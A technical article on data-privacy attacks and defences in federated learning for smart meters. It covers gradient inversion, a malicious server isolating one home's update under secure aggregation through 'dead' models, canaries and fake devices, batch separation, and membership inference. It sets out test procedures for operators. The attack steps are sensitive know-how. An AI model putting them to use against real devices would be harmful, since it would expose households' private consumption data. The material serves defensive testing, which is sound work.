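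A failed attack may mean that the update lacks the information or just that the search got stuck. To tell these apart, the researchers devised a probe for testers who have the true picture. The probe starts from random noise and moves in small steps along a straight line to the picture. At each point, it compares how much a step towards the picture and ten random steps of the same length reduce the distance between the gradients. The score ν is the share of comparisons in which a random step reduces the distance more. When ν is near 0, the gradient points towards the picture, and when it is near 1, the gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. The probe needs about 4,000 gradient computations, while a single attack needs some 10,000, each of which takes more computing.

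Three object detectors of the kind a doorbell camera might use scored between 0.88 and 0.97 in training mode, and full attacks on them produced only noise or vague colour. When the smallest detector, YOLOv8-nano, computed its update in inference mode, where batch normalisation uses fixed statistics, its score fell to 0.00 and the attack recovered faint but visible structure. Normalisation that depends on the current picture seems to protect that picture by tying the gradient to the data the attacker is trying to find.

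Small design choices also affected whether an attack worked. An attack succeeded on one version of the classifier ResNet-18 but failed on another that differs only in the order of operations inside each block. Among modern classifiers at full resolution, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second picture to the batch reduced the result to noise.

A low ν does not guarantee that an attack will work. Two classifiers scored below 0.1 but resisted the attack, probably because many images fit their gradients about equally well. The probe gave 0 for every model at a resolution of 224 × 224, including those that resisted, so it cannot yet screen full-size images. The study also used only one target image per setting.

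The findings on meters and on images are compatible. An attacker must recover 150,528 values for a 224 × 224 colour picture, but only 96 for a meter example. The meter network also has a fully connected first layer and no normalisation. Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply to other kinds of data, and they warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the designs they found vulnerable. Limited data and hardware keep many IoT models small, just as they keep medical ones low-resolution, so a designer should assume that these models leak data until a test shows otherwise.

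Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, also consider gradient matching the most practical type of attack but find its results on images unsatisfactory. They recommend complex networks, larger batches, several local steps and avoiding the sigmoid function, an older alternative to ReLU that makes some attacks easier. In a small fully connected network, however, replacing sigmoid with ReLU creates the zeros that the attack in *SPEAR++* relies on. Guo, Wang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the attacker's error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the resolution. A higher limit permits larger errors but doesn't guarantee them, and the proof assumes a search problem with a single, well-behaved minimum, which neural networks rarely provide.

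### Attackers with learned priors

Valadi and colleagues excluded attackers who train a generative model on similar data. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such a model can improve the attacker's reconstructions. The server first simulates updates from public pictures and attacks them, which produces pairs of blurry reconstructions and originals. It then trains a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, on about 106,000 such pairs so that it learns to turn the blurry reconstructions into the originals. Finally, the server applies this model to the blurry pictures it gets from real updates.

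In a face-recognition test, each device made five passes over 16 pictures before sending its update. The extra step cut the reconstructions' DreamSim score, which measures perceived difference from the originals, from 0.56 to 0.30. The score still fell from 0.54 to 0.37 when the victims' faces came from a different database than the training pictures. A second test used full-size photographs and VGG-16, an older classifier with large fully connected layers. The underlying attack first unmixes the gradients of one such layer. A batch of 256 pictures gave hardly any more protection than a batch of 8, with scores of 0.44 and 0.45, so advice to use larger batches does not hold for every network.

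Part of this improvement may come from the generator rather than the victim's update. A model trained on faces can turn a blur into a convincing face that matches no real person. Valadi and colleagues examined this by starting attacks from the true picture with varying amounts of noise added. For the classifiers that resisted the attack, the quality of the final image depended on the quality of the starting image, which suggests that the gradient contributed little. Carletti and colleagues measured resemblance to the originals, so their gains are real, but a tester still needs to check how closely the generator's output would resemble the original if the attack used the wrong update.

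The equivalent prior for a meter is easy to obtain. A utility has years of consumption data from other homes, and a household's daily consumption follows far fewer patterns than photographs do.

### A Swedish hospital project

Two Swedish healthcare providers piloted federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would need to return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection reviewed the project and concluded in 2023 that the local model weights might contain sensitive information. The authority considered gradient inversion difficult but thought one participant might be able to reconstruct private information from the other. The providers did not extend the project.

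The authority's concern about the other participant was reasonable, because each participant in a federation of two can calculate the other's update from the shared model. It is less clear whether that update would have revealed an individual patient's data, because the models used tables of patient data, which neither the meter study nor the image study tested, and a hospital's update combines data from many patients.

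Valadi and colleagues describe a later, more favourable Swedish view that federated learning can help organisations share data responsibly if they assess its specific risks. They cite a 2026 government inquiry, not a new decision by the privacy authority, so the 2023 assessment may still reflect the authority's view. Either way, an operator would need test results for its own model and data, and the pilot identified no established way to produce them.

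### Changing the update before sending it

A device can alter its update to make inversion harder. The usual methods are pruning (setting the smallest entries to zero), compression (sending each entry with fewer digits or only its sign), and adding random noise. All three need little enough computation to run on a small device, and pruning and compression also save bandwidth.

Pruning does little to protect the readings in the meter network. In a single-example update, each of the 48 readings affects 64 weight gradients, so several entries usually remain for each large reading even after the meter removes nine tenths of them. If all 64 entries for a half-hour are missing, the reading was probably close to zero, which may indicate that nobody was at home.

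Meijer and colleagues compared the three methods on a fully connected forecaster, using quarter-hourly electricity data. One of the attacks, Learning to Invert, trains a network to translate updates directly into data, and its training examples had gone through the same defence. The table gives the error in the inputs:

| Defence | TS-Inverse | Learning to Invert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 | 0.07 |
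| Pruning | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Random noise | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Signs only | 1.05 | 0.32 |

Learning to Invert is much weaker than TS-Inverse against unprotected updates, but adding noise or sending only signs reduces its effectiveness far less. Testing with TS-Inverse alone would have made sending only signs look like an effective defence.

Carletti and colleagues found something similar with faces. After they trained their generator on updates with 95% of the entries removed, its score was 0.30, the same as without a defence. Compression to three bits per entry was a better defence, with a score of 0.53. Noise stopped the attack on photographs once it was strong enough to destroy the initial blurry reconstruction, because the generator then had nothing to improve.

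Newer attacks can defeat a defence that looks strong against older ones, even without being adapted to it. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, compared several defences by how closely the reconstructed pictures matched the originals. They used SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. On chest X-rays, a defence called Soteria, which masks part of the last layer's gradient, kept the scores of three older attacks below 0.04. CI-Net, a newer attack that uses a generator, scored 0.96 against Soteria, which gave no better protection than having no defence. On small colour pictures, adding noise reduced CI-Net's score from 0.99 to 0.29 but lowered the model's accuracy from 91.2% to 85.1%.

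Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient and in proportion to its length. In one setting the noise was about five times as long as the gradient, yet accuracy stayed at 90.3% and CI-Net's score fell to 0.24. This is a better trade-off than ordinary noise achieved, on a network whose sigmoid functions make it easier to invert. The five attacks in the comparison all predate the defence, so the comparison does not test an attacker who trains on the defence's output. Ren and Zhang also derive a differential privacy guarantee, but it assumes that no record's gradient is much larger than the average gradient. The method does not enforce this assumption, which could fail near the end of training, when the average approaches zero but an unusual household's gradient may not.

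Two other recent proposals change what the device sends more selectively. *TIP* (Wang and Su, 2026) adds noise to the fine detail of the most influential tenth of a network's convolution channels. The meter network has no such channels, and an attacker who knows the method could try to match only the unaltered entries. In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each device shares a second network that generates most of the model's weights, but keeps the final layer and the second network's input private. The server therefore lacks some of what it needs for gradient matching, but the shared values still depend on the device's data, and an attacker could treat the missing parts as additional unknowns in the search. Unless the device compresses the second network, it is also larger than the part of the model it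 generates, which is a drawback on a slow radio link.

None of these defences gives a firm guarantee. They can supplement secure aggregation or calibrated noise but are a poor substitute for either.

### A test procedure for one device's update

The following test assumes that the server sees each device's update, as in the fleet without secure aggregation. It also applies to a fleet that uses secure aggregation, because it shows what the server would learn if that protection failed.

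1. Copy the deployed configuration exactly, including the architecture, loss, optimiser and normalisation mode. Test the model's weights from the start, middle and end of training, because a trained model is usually harder to invert.
2. Begin with one example and one local step, then increase both until they match the deployed settings. Include the smallest update a device could ever send. A newly installed meter with two days of readings has only one example, whatever the intended batch size.
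3. Run the attacks from cheapest to most expensive. Start with the division, then try to separate the batch if the first layer uses ReLU. Follow with gradient matching from many random starting points, using priors suited to the data. Finally, train a network to invert updates directly. If the device alters its updates, alter the training examples in the same way.
4. Attack a large number of homes that contributed nothing to the attacker's training data, including some with unusual habits. A batch has no recoverable order, so pair each reconstruction with the true example it fits best.
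5. Measure the error in kWh and compare it with the limit in the threat model. Percentage measures exaggerate errors in small readings. For example, recovering 0.06 kWh instead of 0.02 scores 1.0 on the scale from 0 to 2, although the difference is just 0.04 kWh.
6. Repeat the attack with another home's update and score the result against the first home. This shows how much an attacker could achieve from general knowledge of household consumption.

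The last step may require changing the earlier threat model, which counted an average error below 0.1 kWh as a success. A home that uses 7.2 kWh a day averages 0.15 kWh per half hour, and an attacker who guesses 0.15 every time might meet that limit without seeing an update. A better criterion would require the attack to beat the wrong-update result by a set margin. The tester should also check whether the reconstruction reveals details such as an empty house or a charging car, and report results for the worst-affected homes alongside the average.

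The meter network fails at the first attack if an update comes from one example. The published results are inconclusive for larger batches, so the utility would have to run the remaining steps.

A reassuring result is suspect if the attack also fails on one example and one step, where the division is known to work, because the attack code is then probably faulty. Low numerical precision can also make an attack fail. For YOLOv8-nano, the distance that guides the search varied by only about 0.0000000001 along the probe's path, and Valadi and colleagues recovered nothing until they switched from single to double precision. Other reasons to doubt a result are that the test used only a handful of runs, a single target, attacks that predate the defence, or a model in a different normalisation mode from the deployed one. The utility should repeat the test after any change to the model or training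 software, since reordering the operations in ResNet-18 was enough to make a failed attack succeed.

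## Testing secure aggregation against a dishonest server

The attacks on a single device's update work only if the server can see that update. Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of a group's updates, which keeps an honest-but-curious server from singling out one home. A malicious server can get around this protection without breaking the cryptography, either by influencing what the devices put into the sum or by filling a group with devices it controls.

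### How the masks cancel

Suppose three meters, A, B and C, hold the values 4, 7 and 9, and the server should learn only their sum, 20. Arithmetic is modulo 1,000, so numbers wrap round to 0 at 1,000. Each pair of meters agrees on a secret random number: 512 for A and B, 230 for A and C, and 871 for B and C. The first meter in each pair adds this number to its value, and the second subtracts it from its own.

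| Meter | Value | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +512 + 230 | 746 |
| B | 7 | −512 + 871 | 366 |
| C | 9 | −230 − 871 | 908 |
| Total | 20 | 0 | 2,020, which is 20 modulo 1,000 |

Any single message could stand for any value from 0 to 999. Each mask is added once and subtracted once in the total, so only the sum of the values remains.

Each meter publishes a public key, and any two meters can combine their own private key with the other's public key to reach the same secret. A pseudorandom generator expands that secret into one mask per weight, or 10,416 masks for the meter network, so the meters do not have to send each other long lists of masks. Because updates contain fractions and negative numbers, devices convert them to whole numbers before masking them. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) uses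 whole numbers up to 2²² and calculates modulo 2³². With those settings, a sum over 100 meters would reach at most a tenth of the modulus, so it could not wrap round and give a wrong total.

### What happens when a meter drops out

Suppose C loses its connection after the pairs have agreed on their masks. The other two messages add up to 112 modulo 1,000 instead of 11, because C's half of the masks is missing. To prepare for this, each meter splits its private masking key into shares beforehand and gives one to each of its neighbours, the meters it has agreed on a mask with. A set number of shares, the threshold, is enough to rebuild the key, while fewer reveal nothing. The server collects C's shares from A and B, recomputes the masks 230 and 871, and subtracts them from 112 to get 11 modulo 1,000.

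This repair creates a new risk. C's message may only be late, or a dishonest server may pretend that it never arrived. A server that has both the message and the masks can calculate 908 + 230 + 871 = 2,009, which is 9 modulo 1,000, C's exact value. Each meter therefore adds a second random number, a self-mask, that it does not have in common with any neighbour. If C's self-mask is 300, its message becomes 208, and the same calculation gives 309, which reveals nothing about C's value. The full message from meter i is

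message = value + self-mask + (masks with later meters) − (masks with earlier meters), modulo M

The meters also distribute shares of their self-masks. The server asks a meter's neighbours for shares of its self-mask if its message arrived, or of its masking key if it dropped out. Rajabi and Toorani stress that the server must never rebuild both the self-mask and the masking key for the same meter in one round.

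A malicious server could try to rebuild both of C's secrets by telling half of C's neighbours that C had dropped out and the other half that it had answered. A high threshold prevents this. Suppose C has 99 neighbours, 33 of them collude with the server, and the threshold is 67 shares per secret. The 66 honest neighbours release one share each and the colluders release two each, for a total of 132, but the server needs 134 to rebuild both secrets. However, the round fails if more than 32 neighbours are unavailable, which is a serious constraint for devices that sleep most of the time.

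### What the security proof assumes

The security proof guarantees that the server learns nothing about the inputs beyond what it could work out from their sum. According to *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021), the two most influential protocols, by Bonawitz et al. (2017) and Bell et al. (2020), provide this guarantee even against a malicious server. The 2017 protocol's guarantee also holds if the server colludes with just under a third of the devices.

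The proof assumes that the server has no influence over the inputs 4, 7 and 9. This is reasonable if they are meter readings. In federated learning, however, each input is a model update that a device calculates from the weights the server has just sent, so the server influences the inputs by choosing the weights. The proof covers the summing but not the security of the training process around it.

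Pasquini and colleagues exploit this gap by having the server send different versions of the model to different devices in the same round, which they call model inconsistency.

### Silencing 99 of 100 meters

For a group of 100 meters whose network uses ReLU, the server can make a "dead" copy of the model by setting every weight in the first layer to 0 and every offset in the first two layers to −1. Each first-layer output is then −1 whatever the readings are, and ReLU turns it into 0. A small change to any weight would not alter the forecast, so its gradient is zero. The same is true of every offset except the 48 in the last layer, which no ReLU follows.

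The server sends the dead model to 99 meters and the real one to its target. The sum it receives is

0 + 0 + … + 0 + target's gradient

In 10,368 of the 10,416 entries, the total comes from the target alone. If the target trained on a single example, dividing first-layer gradients as before gives the 48 input readings exactly. The server can then calculate the network's intermediate values, combine them with the last layer's weight gradients to find the missing offset gradients, and recover the next 48 readings.

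The attack also works when devices return updated weights instead of gradients. A dead model's gradients are zero, so training doesn't change it, and the meter returns the same weights it received. The server subtracts 99 copies of those weights from the sum, which leaves the target's updated weights.

The size of the group makes no difference, because every update except the target's is zero. With one target in each of the 50 groups, the utility could target the whole fleet in 100 rounds, alternating these with honest rounds so that the forecaster kept improving. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed recognisable pictures from updates isolated in this way and describe how to extend the attack to networks without ReLU.

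### A canary in two weights

A meter could notice that its gradient is almost all zeros, so Pasquini and colleagues devised a less conspicuous version, the canary gradient. It reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question about the target's data, such as whether a particular record is in the current batch, and two weights are enough to encode that answer.

The server trains the target's copy of the model so that one ReLU output becomes positive only for the record in question. The two weights that control this output then have a non-zero gradient if the record is in the batch and a zero gradient otherwise. In all the other copies, the server sets those two weights to zero, which keeps their gradients at zero. The rest of the model trains almost normally. When the sum arrives, the server checks the entries for those two weights, where any non-zero value can only have come from the target.

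The researchers tested canaries on an image classifier with three collections of pictures. The results were about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 pictures and at least 96% accurate in every setting. The canaries never missed a target record, and the only errors were false alarms caused by similar pictures. The server needs some data of its own to train the canary, but this data need not come from the same collection as the target's. A canary can also detect a general property, so a server might use one to find out whether a home had charged a car overnight.

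### Filling a group with fake devices

A server that can enrol devices can recover a target meter's update without manipulating the model, by grouping the target with 99 fake meters and subtracting their updates from the total.

The security proofs rule out fake devices invented by the server by assuming a public key infrastructure, in which a trusted authority vouches for each device's key. In a meter fleet, that authority could be the utility. If the utility also runs the server, the assumption fails, because the trusted authority is the party that secure aggregation is meant to guard against. A separate body would have to control enrolment, or at least publish a list of keys that outsiders could check against the number of meters installed.

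### Separating a batch and certifying each record

After the server has isolated a home's update, the training examples behind it are still mixed together. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious server can separate them and confirm that each reconstructed record is correct. Confirmation matters for numerical data because a wrong row of readings can look as plausible as the right one, whereas a badly reconstructed face is often obvious.

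The server gives every output of the first layer the same weights but a different offset. Each record therefore produces the same weighted sum at every output, and an output switches on only if that sum exceeds its own threshold. Suppose three records produce sums of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the thresholds are 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The first output switches on for all three records, the second for the last two and the third only for the last. The server also sets the later layers so that their ReLUs always stay on, which lets it put the gradients of different outputs on the same scale. Subtracting the second output's gradient from the first's then leaves only the first record's contribution. Dividing the weight part of this difference by the offset part gives the record's exact values.

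The server has no advance information about where the records lie, so the slice between two thresholds may contain none, one or several. An empty slice gives zero. To distinguish one record from several, the server divides the slice more finely in the next round and randomly changes the last layer's weights, which alters how much each record contributes.

A slice might contain two records, x₁ and x₂, and give 2x₁ + 3x₂ in the first round. If the finer thresholds separate them, the second round might give 4x₁ in one slice and x₂ in another. The server can then rebuild the earlier result by adding half of the first to three times the second. If both records are still in one slice, the second round might give 4x₁ + x₂, and no multiple of that equals 2x₁ + 3x₂. A successful rebuild therefore shows that each non-empty slice contains exactly one record. Diana and colleagues prove that this test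 is correct with probability 1, as long as no record in the slice is a weighted sum of the others.

In the main experiment, one device held 2,048 records from a US census dataset and trained a network with 1,000 outputs in its first layer. The attack recovered all the records in 11 rounds and had certified them by the twelfth. An earlier attack of the same kind took 20 rounds. After four rounds, it had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, which the attacker could not tell apart.

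The researchers also used motion data from the phones of 30 people, with 561 values per record and labels for six activities. Numerical errors prevented either attack from recovering everything, even though the researchers calculated in double precision. Meters that send four-byte numbers would give the attacker less precision.

The main results require the device to compute one gradient over its entire dataset and the dataset to stay the same from round to round. When a device takes several local steps, its weights drift and records can cross the thresholds. In a test with 1,024 census records and 30 attack rounds, the device trained in batches of 128. With one pass over the data per round, the attack recovered 560 records on average and produced about 18 false ones. With five passes, it recovered about 259 and produced 27 false ones. The learning rate was only 0.0001, which limits drift,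 so ordinary training might protect the records better than these figures suggest.

The experiments covered only fully connected networks and tested the attack on one device's gradient without secure aggregation. A server could in principle combine the two methods by sending the crafted model to one meter and the dead model to the other 99 for a dozen rounds. The record-separating attack uses only first-layer gradients, and the dead model sets all of those to zero. The meter network has just 64 first-layer outputs, so the server would have fewer thresholds per round and would probably need more rounds.

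### What an honest sum can reveal

Even when nobody manipulates the models, a sum can contain enough information to reconstruct individual records. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, show this for language models. Their attacker is an honest participant who works out the others' average gradient from successive versions of the shared model and then repeats four steps:

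1. Find the words that occur in the other participants' data. In many language models, each word has its own row of weights, and only the rows of words that occur have a gradient.
2. Assemble candidate sentences from those words, guided by the gradient and by what the model considers fluent.
3. Accept a sentence only if its words' expected gradients all appear in the average in about the same proportion.
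4. Subtract the accepted sentences' gradients, which makes the remaining ones easier to find.

In one test, four participants contributed 32 film-review sentences each. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word, and seven more passes brought the total to 100. In several smaller tests, the attack recovered every sentence. The model represents each word with a fixed number of values. From sums containing up to four times that many words, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly, where earlier attacks recovered none. The success rate fell to about 40% for 512 short sentences and approached zero for much larger sums. The complete attack works only on models whose blocks process their input in parallel. GPT-2 has a different design, and a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences there, of which only 38 were exactly right.

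Limiting the size of the gradients did not change the rate of exact recovery, but every level of random noise tested reduced it to zero. That test did not include an attacker who had adapted to the noise.

The meter forecaster has no rows for words, so this attack does not carry over directly, but the batch-separating attack in *SPEAR++* might. If each of 100 meters computes one gradient on one example, the sum of those gradients is the same, apart from scale, as the gradient of a single batch of 100 examples. Secure aggregation then protects the readings about as well as a large batch does, while also hiding which home each example came from. Diana and colleagues point out that the attack works only when the batch has fewer examples than the network has inputs. The forecaster has 48 inputs, so the attack cannot separate the readings of 100 meters, but it might separate those of 30.

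### Checking that everyone has the same model

Devices can counter model inconsistency most directly by comparing the models they received. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that each device sign a short fingerprint of its model and send it to the others through the server. If the fingerprints differ, the devices stop. The signatures prevent the server from altering the fingerprints, but the comparison can add another round of messages.

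A second version avoids the extra messages by making the masks depend on the model. Each pair of meters calculates its mask from their shared secret and the weights they received. If A and C received different weights, A might add 230 while C subtracts 655. The masks then don't cancel, and the server gets a random number instead of the sum.

*RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) moves the comparison to a few intermediate servers, which might belong to different cloud companies. Each device sends them an authentication code calculated from its model. The check works if at least one intermediate server and two devices are honest. Devices never have to interact with one another, and one setup phase is enough for the whole training process, which would suit small devices. But the method requires finding an intermediary that will not collude with the utility.

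None of these checks detects a crafted model if the server sends it to every device. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that uses one such model to amplify the gradients of a chosen class or feature. If only one home in the group has that feature, the sum exposes it even though all the models match. The checks also don't work when devices are supposed to have different models, as in personalised training or in systems where devices join at different times.

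### Looking for manipulation on the device

A meter can check whether its own gradient is zero and, if so, refuse to take part. If the 99 meters with the dead model all withdraw, too few remain for the server to remove the masks, so the target's update stays hidden. The check takes almost no computation, but it should ignore the last layer's offsets, whose gradient in the meter network is nonzero even when the model is dead.

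This does not stop a canary, because gradients normally contain many zeros and two more would not stand out. Pasquini and colleagues also describe a version without zeros, in which the server sends a well-trained model to most devices and an untrained one to the target. The trained models produce small gradients, so the target's gradient dominates the sum. The server gets a noisier copy of the target's update, but the weights on each device look ordinary.

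Inspecting the weights may catch some attacks. In the attack by Diana and colleagues, all first-layer outputs have identical weights, which a meter could easily detect. The meter should also check for outputs whose weights are multiples of one another, since scaling an output's weights and offset together leaves its threshold unchanged. But this inspection detects only known patterns, and Suimon and colleagues note that it fails when devices receive only part of the model. Cryptographic proofs that the server calculated the model correctly would be more general, but they require a lot of computation.

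### Revealing only entries with enough contributors

Suimon and colleagues change the aggregation so that the server can read an entry of the sum only if at least t devices contributed a non-zero value to it. Each device adds an extra mask to its non-zero entries. A small, randomly chosen set of other users, called decryptors, can calculate these masks. The server sends them a list of each device's non-zero positions, and they return masks only for positions with at least t contributors. If the server falsifies the list, the masks it receives do not match those in the sum.

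When the server sends out 99 dead models, nearly every entry has a single contributor, so the decryptors withhold the masks and the server sees random numbers. To allow for collusion, the designer has to add the largest expected number of colluding devices to the threshold t.

The team simulated updates of five million entries from 256 devices, with 40 decryptors and extra masks on a tenth of the entries. Compared with the protocol they built on, each round took 1.6 seconds longer for a user and 6 seconds longer for the server, and users' traffic rose by 21%. With extra masks on 40% of the entries, a user's computing time rose by a factor of up to 6.4. The researchers recommend protecting the fully connected layers near the input and the output. In the meter network, the first and last layers hold 60% of the weights, but the whole update is almost 500 times smaller than the simulated one.

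The method needs sparse updates, so devices treat small entries as zero. In a test with 100 devices and handwritten digits, the method hardly affected accuracy when the devices had similar data. When each device had only two of the ten digits, accuracy fell by up to 5 percentage points for thresholds of 20 and 30, because fewer devices contributed to the same entries. Smart meters may be closer to the second case, since each one reflects a single household's habits.

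Property inference remains possible because the server and the decryptors can see which positions are non-zero, and a canary attack requires only that information. Even without any manipulation, these positions can suggest when a home used almost no electricity, as they can with pruned updates. Suimon and colleagues explicitly exclude such inferences from their guarantee.

### Setting a minimum group size

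A larger group makes it harder to extract records from an honest sum, but it doesn't protect against dead models. It also gives little protection if the server chooses the members. A minimum group size of 100 is useless if 99 of the members are fake, or if the server can request one sum for 100 meters and another for 99 of the same meters with the same weights.

Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier attack that applies this subtraction over many rounds. The server keeps sending the same weights and uses its records of which devices took part to calculate individual updates. The attack requires devices to train on the same data each time and fails if most take part only once, as phones in a very large system might. A fleet of 5,000 meters that train repeatedly on their stored readings would be more exposed.

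Random grouping helps if the randomness comes from a public source that the utility cannot influence. To leave an average of one real meter in each group of 100, the utility would have to add 495,000 fake meters to its 5,000 real ones. Fewer fakes would still isolate some homes by chance; with 95,000, about 3% of the groups would contain exactly one real meter. Random grouping makes the attack more conspicuous, but it still depends on someone independent of the utility controlling enrolment.

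### Publishing and attesting the server's code

Devices can require the server to run a known program instead of looking for signs of dishonesty. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google does this for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Each phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that names the programs allowed to process it. A separate program called the ledger holds the decryption keys inside a trusted execution environment. It releases a key only to a program that the policy names and that also runs in such an environment. Before uploading, the phone verifies the ledger's attestation and checks that the ledger and the policy appear in a public, tamper-resistant log. Outsiders can inspect the source code of every program in the log.

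The system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. It provides differential privacy with an ε of about 1.1 per device per week. Google's previous method had an ε of 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual reports, which is a very weak guarantee. The ledger prevents the operator from averaging out the noise by repeating the same analysis.

Attestation could address the assumption that fails in federated learning, because devices could accept only weights from an approved program. The attested code would have to cover producing and distributing the model as well as the summing, or the operator could still send crafted weights from outside it. The approach also relies on somebody reading the published code and on the hardware being secure, and researchers keep finding flaws in that hardware.

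### Google's one-message protocol

In May 2026, Google announced a system that combines attested code with a new form of secure aggregation. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) explains that Google's earlier cryptographic protocols required devices to stay online for several rounds of messages, which limited their use. Hardware isolation alone avoids this problem, but it exposes individual data if the hardware fails.

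The new protocol works as follows:

1. Each device encrypts its report and sends it in a single message. The encryption is lattice-based, which means that its security rests on mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions.
2. The server adds up the encrypted reports. This also adds up the reports inside them and the keys that encrypted them.
3. Small committees of devices hold "hints" that help the server unlock the total, with differential privacy noise added. The ability to decrypt is spread over several members, and the key works only for the total.
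4. The server does its part inside a trusted execution environment, whose attestation shows that it is running the published code.

A simplified version with the three meters shows why this is enough. The meters choose the keys 310, 425 and 118, add them to their values and send 314, 432 and 127. The server adds these to get 873. The keys sum to 853, so the exact total is 873 − 853 = 20. The committee holds the keys only in shares and releases a slightly altered sum of them, say 851. The server then obtains 22, the true total plus noise of 2, without anyone having seen an individual meter's value or key.

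The new protocol's main advantage for a device that sleeps is that the device can wake up, send its message and go back to sleep. In the masking protocol, it must agree on masks, distribute shares, send its update and then remain available in case others drop out. Under the new protocol, a gas meter that fails to report leaves no uncancelled masks, so the total excludes it. Only the committee has to be available later, and devices serve on it infrequently and when they can. In a mixed fleet, mains-powered electricity meters could serve on the committee in place of battery-powered gas meters.

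The two layers also protect against different failures. An intruder who broke the hardware isolation would find only encrypted reports and a noisy total. Because the committee adds the noise, a dishonest server cannot skip it. If each device limits the size of its contribution and the noise is large enough to hide one whole contribution, the guarantee holds even when all the other devices report zero. This would be a more fundamental defense against the 99 dead models than any check for zeros.

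Google is using the system to measure how well classifiers work in SafetyCore, an Android service that supports safety features on the phone. This means adding up statistics rather than training a model. Gascón and Raykova say Google is exploring a wider range of computations, but the protocol has not yet been shown to suit federated learning. A training system would still have to control who produces the weights and who enrols devices, including committee members. The announcement gives no message sizes, energy use, committee sizes or minimum number of reports. Lattice-based messages are often considerably larger than the data they encrypt, so a meter on a slow radio link could lose much of the benefit of sending only one message.

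### A test with a modified server

A utility can test its own protections with a modified copy of its server and a group of 100 spare meters. The tester, who knows every meter's data, makes the server misbehave in one way at a time:

| What the modified server does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Sends a dead model to 99 meters and the real one to the last | The meters stop, or the total is random |
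| Changes only two weights in 99 of the models | The same |
| Sends every meter a model with identical first-layer outputs | The meters reject the model |
| Tells some neighbours that a meter dropped out and others that it answered | The server cannot rebuild both of the meter's secrets |
| Enrols extra meters with keys of its own | The enrolment authority refuses them |
| Requests totals for two groups that differ by one meter | The system refuses the second total, or the noise hides the difference |
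| Runs an altered version of the attested program | The meters send nothing |

The tester should first run an honest round and confirm that the total is correct to within the expected noise. Otherwise, a random total in the first two tests might come from a broken protocol rather than a working defence. If the system releases a total during an attack, the tester should compare it with the target's true update and try to reconstruct the readings, since even a noisy copy of them may reveal when a home was empty.

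## Measuring what the trained model reveals and choosing the noise

Even if every update stays hidden, the finished model depends on the readings, and anyone who can query it may learn something about them. The usual test for such leaks is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a home's readings tries to determine whether the model was trained on that home's data. Membership reveals little if the fleet covers all of a utility's customers, but if the utility trained the model only on homes with medical equipment, it reveals that a home has such equipment. A successful attack also shows that the model has memorised something about individual homes, which other attacks might extract.

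### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a model usually forecasts the days it trained on a little better than other days. The simplest attack calculates the model's loss on a record and classifies the record as training data if the loss is below a threshold.

The loss test does not distinguish records the model trained on from records that are easy to predict. Any model can forecast an empty house, even one that was not in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried the test on an image classifier with equal numbers of members and non-members, and it was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where membership should be most certain, only 48% were members.

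Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, allows for the difficulty of each record. The attacker

1. trains many reference models (also called shadow models) on similar data, half of them with the target record and half without,
2. calculates the record's loss on each and fits one bell curve to each half,
3. calculates the record's loss on the released model and divides the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve, and
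4. answers "member" if this ratio exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the forecast error for one home averages 0.10 kWh on reference models trained with its data and 0.14 kWh on those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.02 kWh in both cases. If the released model's error is 0.11 kWh, the likelihood ratio is e^(−0.125) / e^(−1.125), or about 2.7 in favour of membership. For an empty house, the two error distributions nearly coincide, so the ratio stays close to 1 however low the error is.

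### Why to report results at a low false-positive rate

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that an attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Accuracy combines the two. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else with an attack that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first harms somebody. They recommend reporting the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or less. At 0.1%, the loss test found no members, while LiRA found about ten times as many as earlier attacks.

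False positives matter even more when members are rare. In a city where 5,000 of 100,000 homes are in the fleet, an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1% would flag 500 members and 950 other homes, so only 34% of the flagged homes would be members. With a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%, it would flag 250 members and 95 other homes, and 72% of the flagged homes would be members.

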